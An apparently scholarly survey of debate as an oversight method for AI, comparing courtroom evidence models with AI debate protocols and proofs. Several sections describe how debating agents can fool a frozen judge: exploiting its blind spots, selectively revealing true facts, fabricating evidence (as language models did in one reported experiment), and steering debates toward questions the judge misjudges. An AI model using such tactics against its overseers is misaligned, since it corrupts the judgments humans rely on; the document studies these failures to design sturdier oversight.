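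If the judge bars the plaintiff and awards 80 whenever the defendant says nothing, the defendant will prove every figure below 70. Only 18% of cases then remain unproved, 80 is the right award for them on average, and the average squared error falls by about a fifth. Awarding 50 by default does no harm when both parties are present, but a judge who barred the plaintiff and kept awarding 50 would hear nothing from the defendant in 68% of cases and would award too little in most of them.

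### Paying one person to look on both sides

Shin's parties have their information from the start. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to get people to search for it. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates Dewatripont and Tirole's model before extending it. A decision-maker chooses between option A, option B and the status quo. There may be a good reason for A, for B, for both or for neither, and the status quo is best in the last two cases. Each search takes effort *K* and finds a reason with probability *x*. Decisions are easier to verify than information, so the decision-maker can tie pay only to the decision.

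Let *K* be 1 and *x* be 0.4. The advocate for A earns a fee only if the decision is A, which happens when this advocate finds something and the advocate for B does not. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so a fee of about 4.2 just covers the effort. The two advocates' fees total 2 on average, which equals the cost of their two searches.

A single investigator who gets a fee for any decision other than the status quo earns it 40% of the time after one search and only 48% of the time after two, because two opposite findings cancel out. The second search adds *x*(1 − 2*x*), or 8 percentage points, so the fee has to be 12.5 to make it worthwhile, and the average bill rises to 6. Once *x* reaches one half, the second search adds nothing and no fee is large enough. If the investigator sees the first result before starting the second search, no pay based on the decision will work even for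 small *x*, because an investigator who has found a reason for A can only lose the fee by looking for a reason for B.

The case for two advocates therefore depends on the decision-maker's inability to reward evidence directly. If a contract could pay 2.5 for each genuine finding, one investigator would do as well as two advocates. An official who cared about getting the answer right would also do as well. A model trained only on a judge's verdict resembles the investigator in the example, because its reward depends on the decision and it gains nothing by finding facts that support the other side.

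Beniers and colleagues show that timing complicates the comparison. If evidence can turn up in either of two periods, an advocate whose opponent has already found something can at best force a draw, and will stop searching unless a draw pays. The cheapest scheme that keeps both advocates searching pays twice as much for a win as for a draw, and nothing for a loss. A debate between two agents has the same payoff proportions if they split the reward when they tie.

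The drawback is that advocates then collect money for draws they did nothing to bring about. If each side has a good case half the time and each period of searching finds an existing case with probability 0.8, an advocate expects to spend 1.6 on searching and earn 7.5. Letting one advocate search first and basing the second's fee on what the first found removes this surplus when each searches for one period, but it takes more time or leaves less time for each search. Kenton and colleagues' proposer–critic training has a similar order of play, with a fixed rule for the critic's reward.

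### A jury that takes selected evidence at face value

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model a jury that makes two systematic errors. It starts with a prejudice about the case, and it treats the evidence as a random sample even though each side has selected the evidence that helps it. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would justify, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

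It is easy to see how this could happen in a stripped-down contest. Suppose a share *p* of the items of evidence in the world favours the plaintiff. Looking at an item costs 1, each side presents only items that help it, and 100 is at stake. The jury counts *H* items for the plaintiff and *T* for the defendant, and gives the plaintiff the share *H*/(*H* + *T*). The plaintiff pays 1/*p* on average for each useful item, and the defendant pays 1/(1 − *p*). Each stops when one more would not repay its cost:

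100*T*/(*H* + *T*)² = 1/*p* and 100*H*/(*H* + *T*)² = 1/(1 − *p*).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *H*/*T* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so the jury awards exactly the share *p*. The jury misunderstands where the evidence came from but still reaches the right answer, because helpful items are easier to find for the side that has more of them.

The model represents prejudice as imaginary items of evidence that the jury counts before the trial begins. With *p* = 0.6, the equilibrium totals are *H* = 14.4 for the plaintiff and *T* = 9.6 for the defendant. If the jury starts with two imaginary items for the plaintiff and eight for the defendant, the plaintiff produces 12.4 more, the defendant produces 1.6 more, and the jury still ends at 60%. The side that the jury dislikes works harder and the other side relaxes. This correction fails when the prejudice is so strong that one side need not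 produce anything. If the jury started with 40 imaginary items for the defendant and none for the plaintiff, the defendant would produce nothing, the plaintiff would stop after about nine items, and the jury would award about 18%.

Equal costs matter just as much. If searching costs the plaintiff half as much as it costs the defendant, the ratio *H*/*T* doubles. A plaintiff who deserves 40% then gets 57%, and in a court that decides for whoever has the better case, the plaintiff wrongly wins. Higher stakes would not help, because both sides would produce more evidence in the same distorted proportion.

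The economist Gordon Tullock objected to adversarial procedure on similar grounds. Part of the money spent in an adversarial trial comes from a party who wants the court to get the answer wrong, and that money buys persuasion too. In the contest above, with *p* = 0.6 and no prejudice, each side spends 24, so the litigants spend 48 of the 100 at stake, half of it on the weaker case. An investigator who spent the same 48 on a random sample would estimate *p* with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. So the spending Tullock objected to does buy some accuracy when the parties know *p* and have equal search costs. With a twofold difference in costs, the adversarial error in the example is 17 points, and the investigator is clearly the better choice.

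In Parisi's *Rent-Seeking through Litigation* (2000), the procedure can lie anywhere between purely adversarial and purely inquisitorial, and each litigant chooses how much effort to put in to maximise their own return. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial trials always deliver a given level of justice at a lower social cost. They also find that the inquisitorial rule may still be better, because the state controls all the spending on investigation, whereas under the adversarial rule the defendant's wealth limits the search.

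The judge's accuracy also depends on how the judge combines the evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adversarial court, whose estimate depends on the most favourable item from each party, with a neutral investigator who averages a sample. Neither is always more accurate. Suppose there are ten measurements, one party presents the highest, the other presents the lowest, and the judge takes the midpoint. The midpoint's standard error is about a third smaller than that of the average of all ten if measurement errors are spread evenly over a range, but about a third larger if they follow a bell curve.

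When data are skewed, the midpoint is wrong in a predictable direction. If losses follow an exponential distribution, in which most are small and a few are very large, the midpoint between the smallest and largest of ten losses averages 1.5 times the true mean. With a hundred losses, it averages 2.6 times the true mean. Here more searching makes the error worse, and opposition does not cancel it, because the party who wants a high figure can find very large losses, while the other party has no equally extreme low ones to cite.

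### Cross-examination

Lawyers also attack each other's evidence, as critics do in debate. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a party that cannot forge evidence but may have left out something damaging. The opponent designs questions to persuade the court that something was left out. Fluet and Lanzi find that such questioning, without a chance for the other side to repair the damage, tends to make decisions worse.

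Suppose 100 plaintiffs present favourable evidence. Seventy are in the right and have disclosed everything, while 30 are in the wrong and have hidden the document that would show it. Without cross-examination, the court finds for all 100 and makes 30 mistakes. A clever cross-examiner wants to make as many plaintiffs as possible look evasive, but if too many honest ones do, the court will stop treating evasiveness as a bad sign. The cross-examiner therefore does best with questions that make all 30 dishonest plaintiffs and 30 honest ones look evasive. Half of the plaintiffs who look evasive are then in the wrong, which is just enough for a court that decides ties in favour of the defendant to rule against them all. The court still makes 30 mistakes, but they are now all against honest plaintiffs.

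But a plaintiff with favourable evidence used to win every time and now wins 40% of the time, so plaintiffs have less reason to look for evidence. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, the average error rises because of this chilling effect. Allowing further questions from the plaintiff's own lawyer afterwards restores the credibility of some honest witnesses and some dishonest ones, and the gain from the honest ones outweighs the loss from the dishonest ones. For any given amount of evidence, decisions are then better than with no questioning. The chilling effect remains, so whether questioning improves decisions overall depends on how large that effect is.

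All this assumes that the court knows how cross-examiners behave. If the court took every stumble as proof of dishonesty, the cross-examiner would have no reason to hold back. A line of questioning that tripped up all 100 plaintiffs would lead the court to make 70 mistakes. A language-model judge that marks an answer down whenever a critic makes it sound doubtful would have the same weakness. A right of reply would help only if the judge gave the reply proper weight.

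### What happens with real people

Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) compared the two procedures experimentally in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*. They prejudiced some participants by first showing them similar cases in which the accused was plainly guilty. Participants then heard balanced evidence in a new case, either from two opposed presenters or from a single neutral one. The prejudice affected their judgments less when two sides presented the evidence. This fits Froeb and Kobayashi's conclusion, but the cause must be different, because the evidence was the same under both procedures and no lawyer could have made up for the prejudice by finding more.

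In a companion experiment, *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), law students played lawyers who could buy facts about a case. Those working for one client searched harder when the early facts went against that client, which made the evidence before the court look more balanced than the underlying facts. In the stripped-down contest, a side with only 40% of the items in its favour would bring the jury to an even split if it searched 50% more than its opponent. Across the two experiments, opposing lawyers weakened the judge's prejudice but introduced a bias in the evidence.

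Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, varied what each party knew about a damaging fact. The inquisitorial procedure was better at revealing the fact when only one party knew it, while the adversarial procedure was better when the other party had some clue to it. One would expect this if an advocate's advantage lies in knowing which questions to ask, since an opponent who has no idea that a document exists cannot press for it.

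Good evidence on the effect of unequal lawyers comes from Philadelphia, where the courts gave about one in five murder defendants a public defender and the rest an appointed private lawyer, almost at random. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) found that the public defenders' clients had a 19% lower conviction rate and a 62% lower chance of a life sentence. These figures don't show which verdicts were correct. But the two groups should have contained similar proportions of guilty people, so a gap that large means the outcome depended heavily on something other than the facts.

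### From lawyers to models

Using two copies of one language model as the advocates removes much of this inequality, an advantage over courts, since neither copy has a better education or a larger budget. But equal skill isn't enough for Froeb and Kobayashi's result, which also requires that evidence for the true side be cheaper to find. If each advocate could make up a convincing item at a cost of 1, whichever side it was on, the equations above would give *H* = *T*, and the jury would split the award evenly whatever the truth. A designer who wants Froeb and Kobayashi's result to carry over to language models has to make false arguments harder to produce than true ones.

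In court, witnesses who lie risk prosecution for perjury, and discovery rules oblige parties to hand over certain documents before trial. Fluet and Lanzi, like Shin, assume that nobody can forge evidence. Competition may also discourage forgery, since Emons and Fluet report from earlier work that a party has less incentive to fabricate evidence when it faces an opponent than when it testifies alone. Most of these models don't cover a debater that can invent a quotation without consequences. They apply better where software can check each quotation against a source.

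The amount of practice is a larger difference. A lawyer may appear before the same judge a few dozen times, and the students in the experiments had no chance to learn what swayed their judge. Training can put a model in front of one frozen judge many thousands of times. The prejudice in the 1972 experiment was also crude enough that any opponent could guess it. When an advocate has discovered an obscure weakness in the judge, its opponent may not have found it, or may be unable to use it while arguing for the true answer.

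Several of the results in favour of advocates also assume a judge who draws the right conclusion when a party offers no proof. Shin's arbitrator has to know which party should have had proof, and a frozen judge will not revise its answer as the advocates change. The designer can write a burden of proof into the judge's instructions, but a burden that suits easy questions may be wrong for hard ones. In the earlier example, ruling against a silent plaintiff gave a 5% error rate. If plaintiffs could prove the truth only 20% of the time on harder questions, and defendants could do so 80% of the time, the same instruction would give a 40% error rate, while ruling against a silent defendant would give 10%.

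Legal research also compares opposing advocates with a different alternative than AI research usually does. Thibaut and Walker's single presenter was neutral, and Shin's investigator wants the right answer. AI researchers more often compare debate with consultancy, where a single advocate wants to win. Debate should look better against consultancy than against a neutral investigator, so showing that debate beats consultancy would not tell a designer who could train a neutral investigator whether to prefer debate.

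## Debates in which each side can only reveal true evidence

Most of the courtroom models rule out forged evidence but give the parties different budgets, burdens of proof and chances to search. In a simpler debate, both sides know all the facts, and each can only choose which ones to show the judge.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues built a debate of this kind from images of handwritten digits. Two agents see the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, sees only the pixels they reveal. One agent claims the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they take turns revealing a pixel until the judge has seen four or six. The network scores every digit, and the agent whose digit scores higher wins. The researchers trained the network on randomly chosen pixels before the debates and then froze it, because training it alongside the debates would have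 required the right answers.

| How often the correct digit wins | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No agents, random pixels | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Debate in which the liar may change its claim | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Debate in which the liar commits to one digit | 88.9% | 85.2% |

In the committed version, the liar played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted as the winner if it won any of them. Both agents planned their moves by simulating thousands of continuations against the actual judge, so the liar could find the judge's weaknesses without training. But the baseline had no advocates, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent. An honest agent choosing all six pixels alone might have done better.

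The rules prevent an agent from misreporting a pixel. In the committed version, they also prevent it from changing its claim, for example from a 3 to an 8, when the pixels count against its first claim. Commitment alone added 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four.

The liar can still choose which pixels to reveal, and a rule that agents could reveal only pixels containing ink also helped it. The honest agent could not point to a gap, and a 5 can look like an 8 with a stroke missing, or a 4 like a 9. When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the ink-only rule, since one blank pixel where an 8 would have ink could have shown that the digit was not an 8. The error is truth-correlated and comes partly from the rules of the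 debate.

This was an early demonstration, and few facts are easier to check than a pixel. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the results promising but asked whether telling the truth would still be easier than lying in domains where people can't easily check each statement.

### Two facts out of five

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, worked out what rules a listener should set when there is no time to hear everything. In a version of one of their examples, an expert has written five reports, one for each weekday, saying whether channel A or channel B has the better programmes that day. The listener wants the channel that wins on most days but has time for only two reports. Two advocates, one for each channel, know all five reports but can show only those that favour their own side. The 32 possible combinations of reports are equally likely.

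Suppose A's advocate wins by showing any two favourable reports. The advocate can do this in 26 of the 32 cases. In ten of those 26 (38%), A is better on exactly two of the five days, so B is the better channel and the listener is wrong. If someone had drawn those two reports at random, the chance that A also won at least one of the other three days, and so was the better channel, would be 7/8.

The listener can do better by demanding two reports from the same group of days, either Monday to Wednesday or Thursday and Friday. An advocate with three favourable days always has at least two in one group, so a deserving A never loses. An undeserving A wins in only four cases. The grouping makes the demand harder to meet for an advocate with little evidence, even though it has nothing to do with television.

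The best rule of this kind uses both advocates and makes three mistakes. A's advocate shows one report, and B's advocate wins only by replying with a day from this list:

- Monday: Tuesday
- Tuesday: Wednesday or Friday
- Wednesday: Thursday
- Thursday: Tuesday or Friday
- Friday: Monday or Thursday

The strength of a reply depends on the argument it answers, even though all five reports carry the same amount of information. People seem to have a similar intuition. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday or Thursday was the better reply to Tuesday, about 69% chose Wednesday. The two economists suggest that listeners treat skipping Wednesday as an admission that it favours the other side, an inference that may be a sensible way to use limited time rather than a fallacy.

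Allowing false claims improves the result further. Suppose A's advocate names three days and claims A is better on each, and B's advocate wins by showing that one of these claims is false. A's advocate then gains nothing by lying, and the listener makes no mistakes and reads at most one report.

Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the listener reads every report correctly. In the last column of the table, the listener instead takes Wednesday's report to favour A whatever it says, so A's advocate can always use that report and B's advocate never can.

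| Rule | Mistakes in 32 cases | Mistakes if the listener misreads Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| A shows any two days | 10 | 14 |
| A shows two consecutive days | 5 | 10 |
| A shows two days from one group | 4 | 10 |
| A and B each show one day at the same time | 5 | 8 |
| A shows one day and B replies from the list | 3 | 8 |
| A claims three days and B refutes one | 0 | 6 |

A listener who read all five reports but misread Wednesday's would also make six mistakes, so the rule that allows claims adds none. It also can't correct the listener's mistakes. In all six cases, A is better on two other days and A's advocate claims Wednesday as the third.

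These figures also assume that the listener follows the announced rule. If the listener can decide freely after hearing both sides, the three-mistake rule is still an equilibrium, but there is also a more natural equilibrium with seven mistakes. In that equilibrium, A's advocate shows A's earliest good day, and B's advocate replies with B's first good day after that. The listener treats every skipped day as a concession.

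### One advocate and one check

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) turned to a single advocate who can say anything to a listener who can check only one fact. Suppose a job applicant has two past performance scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and deserves the job if the scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores what the applicant says, checks the first score and hires if it is at least 1/2 will be wrong a quarter of the time.

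The employer can instead let the applicant say which score to check and hire if it is at least 2/3. The error rate falls to one sixth, and no other rule does better. But the employer has to raise the threshold. A threshold of 1/2 makes sense for a score that nobody selected, but applied to the applicant's better score it brings the error rate back to one quarter. For a threshold *t* of at least 1/2, the error rate is

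(1 − *t*)² + (2*t* − 1)²/2.

Any threshold between 1/2 and 5/6 works better than ignoring the applicant, and a threshold of 0.6 gives an error rate of 18%. The employer therefore only has to be roughly right about how much to discount selected evidence.

A judge sometimes makes fewer mistakes when the advocate can't predict which claim will be checked. Suppose a job applicant qualifies if at least two of three facts are true. The applicant names two, and the employer tosses a coin to decide which one to check. Of the eight possible cases, the employer gets 1.5 wrong on average, but would get at least two wrong under any rule without randomness.

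Glazer and Rubinstein trace the remaining errors to the employer's ability to check only one fact. When two undeserving applicants each differ from a deserving one in a single fact, one check can expose at most one of them. The chances of a mistake across the three applicants must therefore add up to at least 1, whatever rule the employer uses. With two facts, the best rule still errs at most a third of the time.

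### When the judge forgets who chose the evidence

The judge in Kovařík and Carey's simplified debates weighs each fact correctly but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to show. If the facts are independent evidence, their log-odds add up, and each debater does best by showing its strongest facts first.

This is enough for true evidence to mislead. Suppose the judge starts undecided. The true side has ten modest pieces of evidence worth 0.5 each in log-odds, and the false side has two striking ones worth 1.5 each. Together they come to 5 − 3 = 2, so someone who saw everything would give the true answer a probability of 88%. The judge's final belief depends on how many turns each side gets:

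| Turns per side | Judge's probability for the true answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |

After two turns each, the false side has revealed all its evidence, while the true side still has eight pieces left. The judge's error, in log-odds, is the difference between the evidence the two sides have not revealed. A judge who considered how each side selects its evidence could do better with four turns each, because the false side would spend its last two on irrelevant facts, a sign that it had run out of evidence.

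Kovařík and Carey leave open how well debate works when the judge starts with a mistaken belief. In this example, debate does nothing to correct the belief, which adds a constant to the log-odds that remains after both sides have shown all their evidence. A prejudice of more than 2 against the true answer therefore reverses the verdict, even with ten turns each. The debaters can't make up for the prejudice by finding more evidence, as Froeb and Kobayashi's litigants could, because there is no more to find.

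If the honest debater has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on, the judge will reach the right answer. Kovařík and Carey show that if there is even one fact too many to reveal, the judge's error can be as large as possible. For example, suppose a plant is safe only if all four of its valves work, and each debater has three turns. The honest debater shows three working valves while the liar shows irrelevant facts. If the judge thinks each valve has only a 10% chance of working, the judge's final estimate that the plant is safe is 10%, the chance that the fourth valve works. The lower the judge thinks that chance is, the closer the estimate gets to zero. As with the silent seller, a judge who considered the liar's incentives would conclude that the plant is safe, because a liar who knew of a broken valve could have won at once by revealing it.

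Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for such failures by swapping the speaking order. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. The test works for questions where each new fact reverses the judge's opinion. For example, if the question is whether the number of faulty parts is odd or even, and the judge expects no faults beyond those revealed, the last speaker can win by revealing one more. But the test doesn't detect the failure in the valve example, because the liar does equally well speaking first or second.

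### Letting the number of arguments decide

The side that is right usually has more true evidence to choose from, and a judge can use this without hearing all of it. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have mostly coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one answer and 8 support the other. Two economists know all the cases and argue for opposite answers. Each can produce a few genuine examples, so the politician cannot tell from those examples who is right.

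The politician can rank all possible arguments at random, announce the ranking, and declare whoever presents the higher-ranked argument the winner. Each available argument is equally likely to rank highest, so the side that should lose wins with probability equal to its share of them. With one example each, the error rate is 8/40, or 20%. If one side had nine arguments and the other had one, the error rate would be 10%.

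The politician can reduce the chance of error by asking each economist for a bundle of four examples. An economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 different bundles, while one with 8 can form only 70. Ranking the bundles at random therefore picks the wrong economist only about 0.2% of the time, and the politician still checks just eight examples. If each economist knows which examples the other has, a more elaborate rule brings the error below 0.004%. This rule marks a few bundles at random as eligible and picks a random winner for each pair of eligible bundles. The economist with many eligible bundles can almost always find one that beats every bundle the other could present.

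Heckett and Conitzer prove that when the sides don't know each other's arguments, the random ranking is close to the best rule that works in general. At nine against one, for example, in some situations no rule gets the error below 5.6%. A particular situation may still allow a perfect rule, but deciding whether it does is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. The judge must also be able to commit to any table of verdicts, which may be impossible in a debate with several rounds.

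A more basic limitation is that the ranking counts arguments without weighing them. If the true side has one conclusive proof and the false side has nine weak but genuine points, the false side wins 90% of the time. The rule is also vulnerable to a judge who sometimes accepts fabricated arguments. Suppose the side with one genuine argument can also invent 1,000 more, of which the judge wrongly accepts 1%. It then has 11 usable arguments against nine and wins 55% of the time instead of 10%. If both sides invent 1,000, it wins 37% of the time, so equal access to the judge's error reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

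### When the judge can check nothing

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analyse debates in which both sides can say anything without penalty. They show that these debates always have a babbling equilibrium, in which the speeches carry no information about the answer and the judge does best to ignore them. An advocate's chance of winning depends only on what the two sides say and what the judge already knew. The judge hears the same speeches whichever answer is true, as with the seller who always claims grade 5 and the rival who always claims grade 1.

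Chen and colleagues present this as a worst case and say it is compatible with experiments in which debate helped. They think the debaters in those experiments reached a better equilibrium. That explanation seems too optimistic for debaters who know the answer. Their game is the same zero-sum game whether the answer is yes or no, so every equilibrium gives each advocate the same chance of winning in both cases. The verdict therefore can't track the truth beyond what the judge already knew. If a debate does help, either the debaters are not playing optimally or some other assumption has failed.

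One doubtful assumption is that the judge has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is prime, and one debater says that it equals 89 × 97. The judge may not have found those factors, but it can easily multiply them. A debater could name any two numbers, but if 8,633 were prime, no two smaller whole numbers would give the right product. So debaters can make the same speeches whichever answer is true, but the speeches don't work equally well in both cases. A judge who can check a step of reasoning is in much the same position as one who can check a pixel.

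Real judges can also do worse than ignoring the debate. Chen and colleagues had pairs of language models debate whether another model's answer contained a mistake. For four of the six pairs, the debates scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better of the two models working alone, on a scale that penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms. Debaters invented evidence and exaggerated their confidence. The researchers had instructed the models to win but had not trained them against the judge. The experiment therefore shows that persuasive falsehoods can work, but it doesn't show that the debaters had reached a babbling equilibrium.

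Chen and colleagues instead propose a collaborative debate that rewards each side for how much information its messages give about the right answer. Their experiments encouraged this behaviour with instructions. Training with this reward would again require knowing the right answers.

### What a few checks can and cannot do

A single check can deter lies about many claims if the debaters choose where to use it. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. If one player says that a certain spot is green because it is the cat's eye, the other can win by revealing that it isn't green, and not doing so amounts to conceding the point. Irving and colleagues played only informally but found it extremely difficult to lie. Kovařík and Carey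 leave lies out of their model for a similar reason, since a debater has nothing to gain by lying when the opponent can expose the lie and the judge can test and punish it.

The threat of being checked doesn't deter a debater who misleads with true facts, because the opponent has no false claim to expose. Suppose the question is whether a drug trial succeeded, and the dishonest side reveals that the freezer holding the samples failed one night. The honest side must then spend a turn showing that the staff had already moved the samples. In Kovařík and Carey's version of this tactic, an alarming fact can take one turn to raise and several to answer. If each answer takes two turns, the honest side falls further behind with each new fact and may not answer them all before the debate ends. A longer debate would help the honest side only if the dishonest side eventually ran out of alarming facts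 and the judge gave each explanation as much weight as the fact it answered.

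## Proof protocols when a fraction of the judge's answers is wrong

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need, shows that a single well-placed check can settle the result of an enormous computation. But the verdict then depends on one answer from the judge, and an error in that answer can reverse it.

### One question that settles a large computation

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,024, and the judge can test a single number but has no time to test a thousand. Irving and colleagues used prime counting to show how a debate can still settle such a question. Alice gives a total and splits it between the lower and upper halves of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, which add up to 172. If Alice claims 173, at least one of her two smaller counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the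 same way. After ten splits only one number remains, and Alice has claimed, for example, that 1,001 is prime. The judge finds that it equals 7 × 11 × 13, and Bob wins. If Alice had given the true counts, Bob would have had no false count to attack.

The debate follows one path through a tree of sub-questions, so doubling the range adds only one round. Irving and colleagues proved a general version for judges limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With optimal play, debates of polynomial length can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof writes the question as a chain of alternating choices,

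∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next move, and so on, until the judge H says yes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of queries the judge must answer grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This saves the judge's time but leaves few other answers to outweigh a wrong one.

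### How one misjudged question decides a debate

A debate of 20 alternating moves, with two options at each move, has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible final questions. Suppose the judge is wrong on a random 1% of them. If the honest debater plays a fixed strategy, only the opponent's ten choices remain open, and they lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 final questions. The judge gets about ten of those wrong, and the opponent needs to reach only one of them to win. The chance that the judge gets none of the 1,024 wrong is about 1 in 30,000.

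The prime-counting example shows why an honest debater may have no way to win. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 1,001 is prime. Alice claims a total of 173, which is one too many, and always puts the extra prime in the half that contains 1,001. Her other counts are correct, so Bob has only one false count to attack in each round, and each attack brings the debate closer to 1,001, where the judge will side with Alice.

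An honest debater can steer away from the judge's errors only by knowing where they are and having more than one sound move. Suppose the honest side always has two moves that would win before a perfect judge, the judge's errors are independent, and the opponent moves last. If the honest side loses a share *p* of positions at one stage, then two moves earlier it loses a share

(2*p* − *p*²)².

When the opponent moves, a position is bad for the honest side if either of the two options is bad, but when the honest side moves, it is bad only if both are. If the judge's error rate is 1%, the share of positions that are bad for the honest side falls to 0.04% after one pair of moves and below one in a million after two. The share shrinks towards zero as moves are added whenever the judge's error rate is below about 38%.

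Clustered errors are far more dangerous. If the opponent follows a fixed plan, the honest side's ten choices lead to 1,024 final questions, only 0.1% of the million. If the judge is wrong on all of them, the honest side loses whatever it chooses. In the same debate, the honest side can therefore win despite an error rate of more than 30% when the errors are random, but lose at a rate of 0.1% when they cover those 1,024 questions. Systematic errors probably lie between these extremes, since questions of the same kind are likely to be close together in the tree.

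### Why a theorem about noise does not cover bias

The PSPACE theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one version, debater A writes out every step of the computation, debater B points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

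People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the main theorem lets the judge's answers be random. Suppose a researcher wants to review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw. For each study, A states the probability that a human rater will see a clear flaw, say 3/4. If B disputes the figure, human raters look at the study, and A wins if close to three quarters of them see a flaw. Otherwise, the debaters generate a random number that neither controls, use it to answer yes with probability 3/4 and no otherwise, and continue.

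Small errors in these probabilities can add up over many steps. The theorem therefore assumes that the computation is *K*-Lipschitz, which means that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final yes changes by less than *K*δ. The number of judge queries grows with *K*² but not with the length of the computation. At *K* = 1, the published protocol still draws about 20 million samples of the disputed step, so the theorem describes how the number of queries grows but does not give a practical number.

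The computation can average out random error by asking enough questions. More samples don't correct bias, because the theorem takes the raters' answers as the standard of correctness. If 90% of raters see a flaw in a sound study, an honest A has to say 90%, and more samples will confirm that figure. The Lipschitz condition limits the harm from a slight bias across all questions. If every probability is within 2 percentage points of the right one and *K* is 5, the final probability is off by less than 10 points. But if raters are reliably wrong about even one question, its probability is off by nearly 100 points, and the bound becomes useless. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong on a limited subset of questions.

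### Letting the opponent overrule some answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate protocol that assumes the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. The fraction is measured under a distribution μ, which gives the frequency of each question. Alice argues for a statement and Bob argues against it. Bob also chooses a classifier that rejects at most a fraction ε of questions under μ. Whenever the debate needs the judge's answer to a rejected question, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.

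If both debaters have unlimited computing power, then in equilibrium Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of questions. This protects the judge because, if Alice's statement is false, Bob can reject exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and supply the correct answers. The debate then runs as it would with a perfect judge, and Alice loses.

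Bob can also overrule correct answers, so Alice may lose even when her statement is true. Her win is therefore evidence for the statement, but her loss may mean only that her argument was too fragile. A true argument is sure to win if it still holds with wrong answers to a fraction 2ε of the questions, since the judge may get ε wrong and Bob may overrule correct answers to another ε.

Suppose Alice claims that most of a contract's 1,000 clauses meet some standard, and the judge would approve 600. With ε = 1% and equal weight on each clause, Bob can overrule ten answers. Alice can concede all ten and still have a majority, with 590. But if she claims that all 1,000 clauses meet the standard, Bob can defeat the claim by overruling one answer.

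Bob's classifier has to cover every possible question, so it is far too large to write down. Irving instead saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters have seen the main question. To learn whether Bob rejects a question, the designer asks Cliff and then resets it, so no answer can depend on earlier ones. The designer can also check that Cliff doesn't reject too many questions by sampling from the distribution μ, and this check needs no human judgement. Alice and Bob then debate, both knowing how Cliff will respond.

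The drawback is that Cliff has to work out in advance which answers will matter. Irving considered building up Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but different branches can lead to the same question, so there is no simple way to divide the allowance among them. He was also unsure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. The equilibrium would then cover only sets of errors that an efficient classifier can identify.

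### Natural questions and the questions debaters choose

The protection depends on which distribution μ is. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the final questions that trained debaters lead the judge to. If the judge is wrong on 1% of natural questions and the debaters learn to end half their debates on those questions, the same judge is then wrong in 50% of debates.

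If the judge's error rate is ε on naturally occurring questions, and no question is more than *c* times as common in debates as it is naturally, the error rate in debates is at most *c*ε. With ε = 1% and *c* = 5, that is at most 5%. But if a 20-move debate could end on any of a million questions, all equally common naturally, and always ended on the same one, *c* would be about a million.

The designer could instead measure ε against the induced distribution, since running the trained debaters shows which questions they reach. But as Irving notes, the error rate on those questions would still be an assumption. It would be harder to defend than an assumption about people alone, because training rewards debaters for finding questions that the judge gets wrong.

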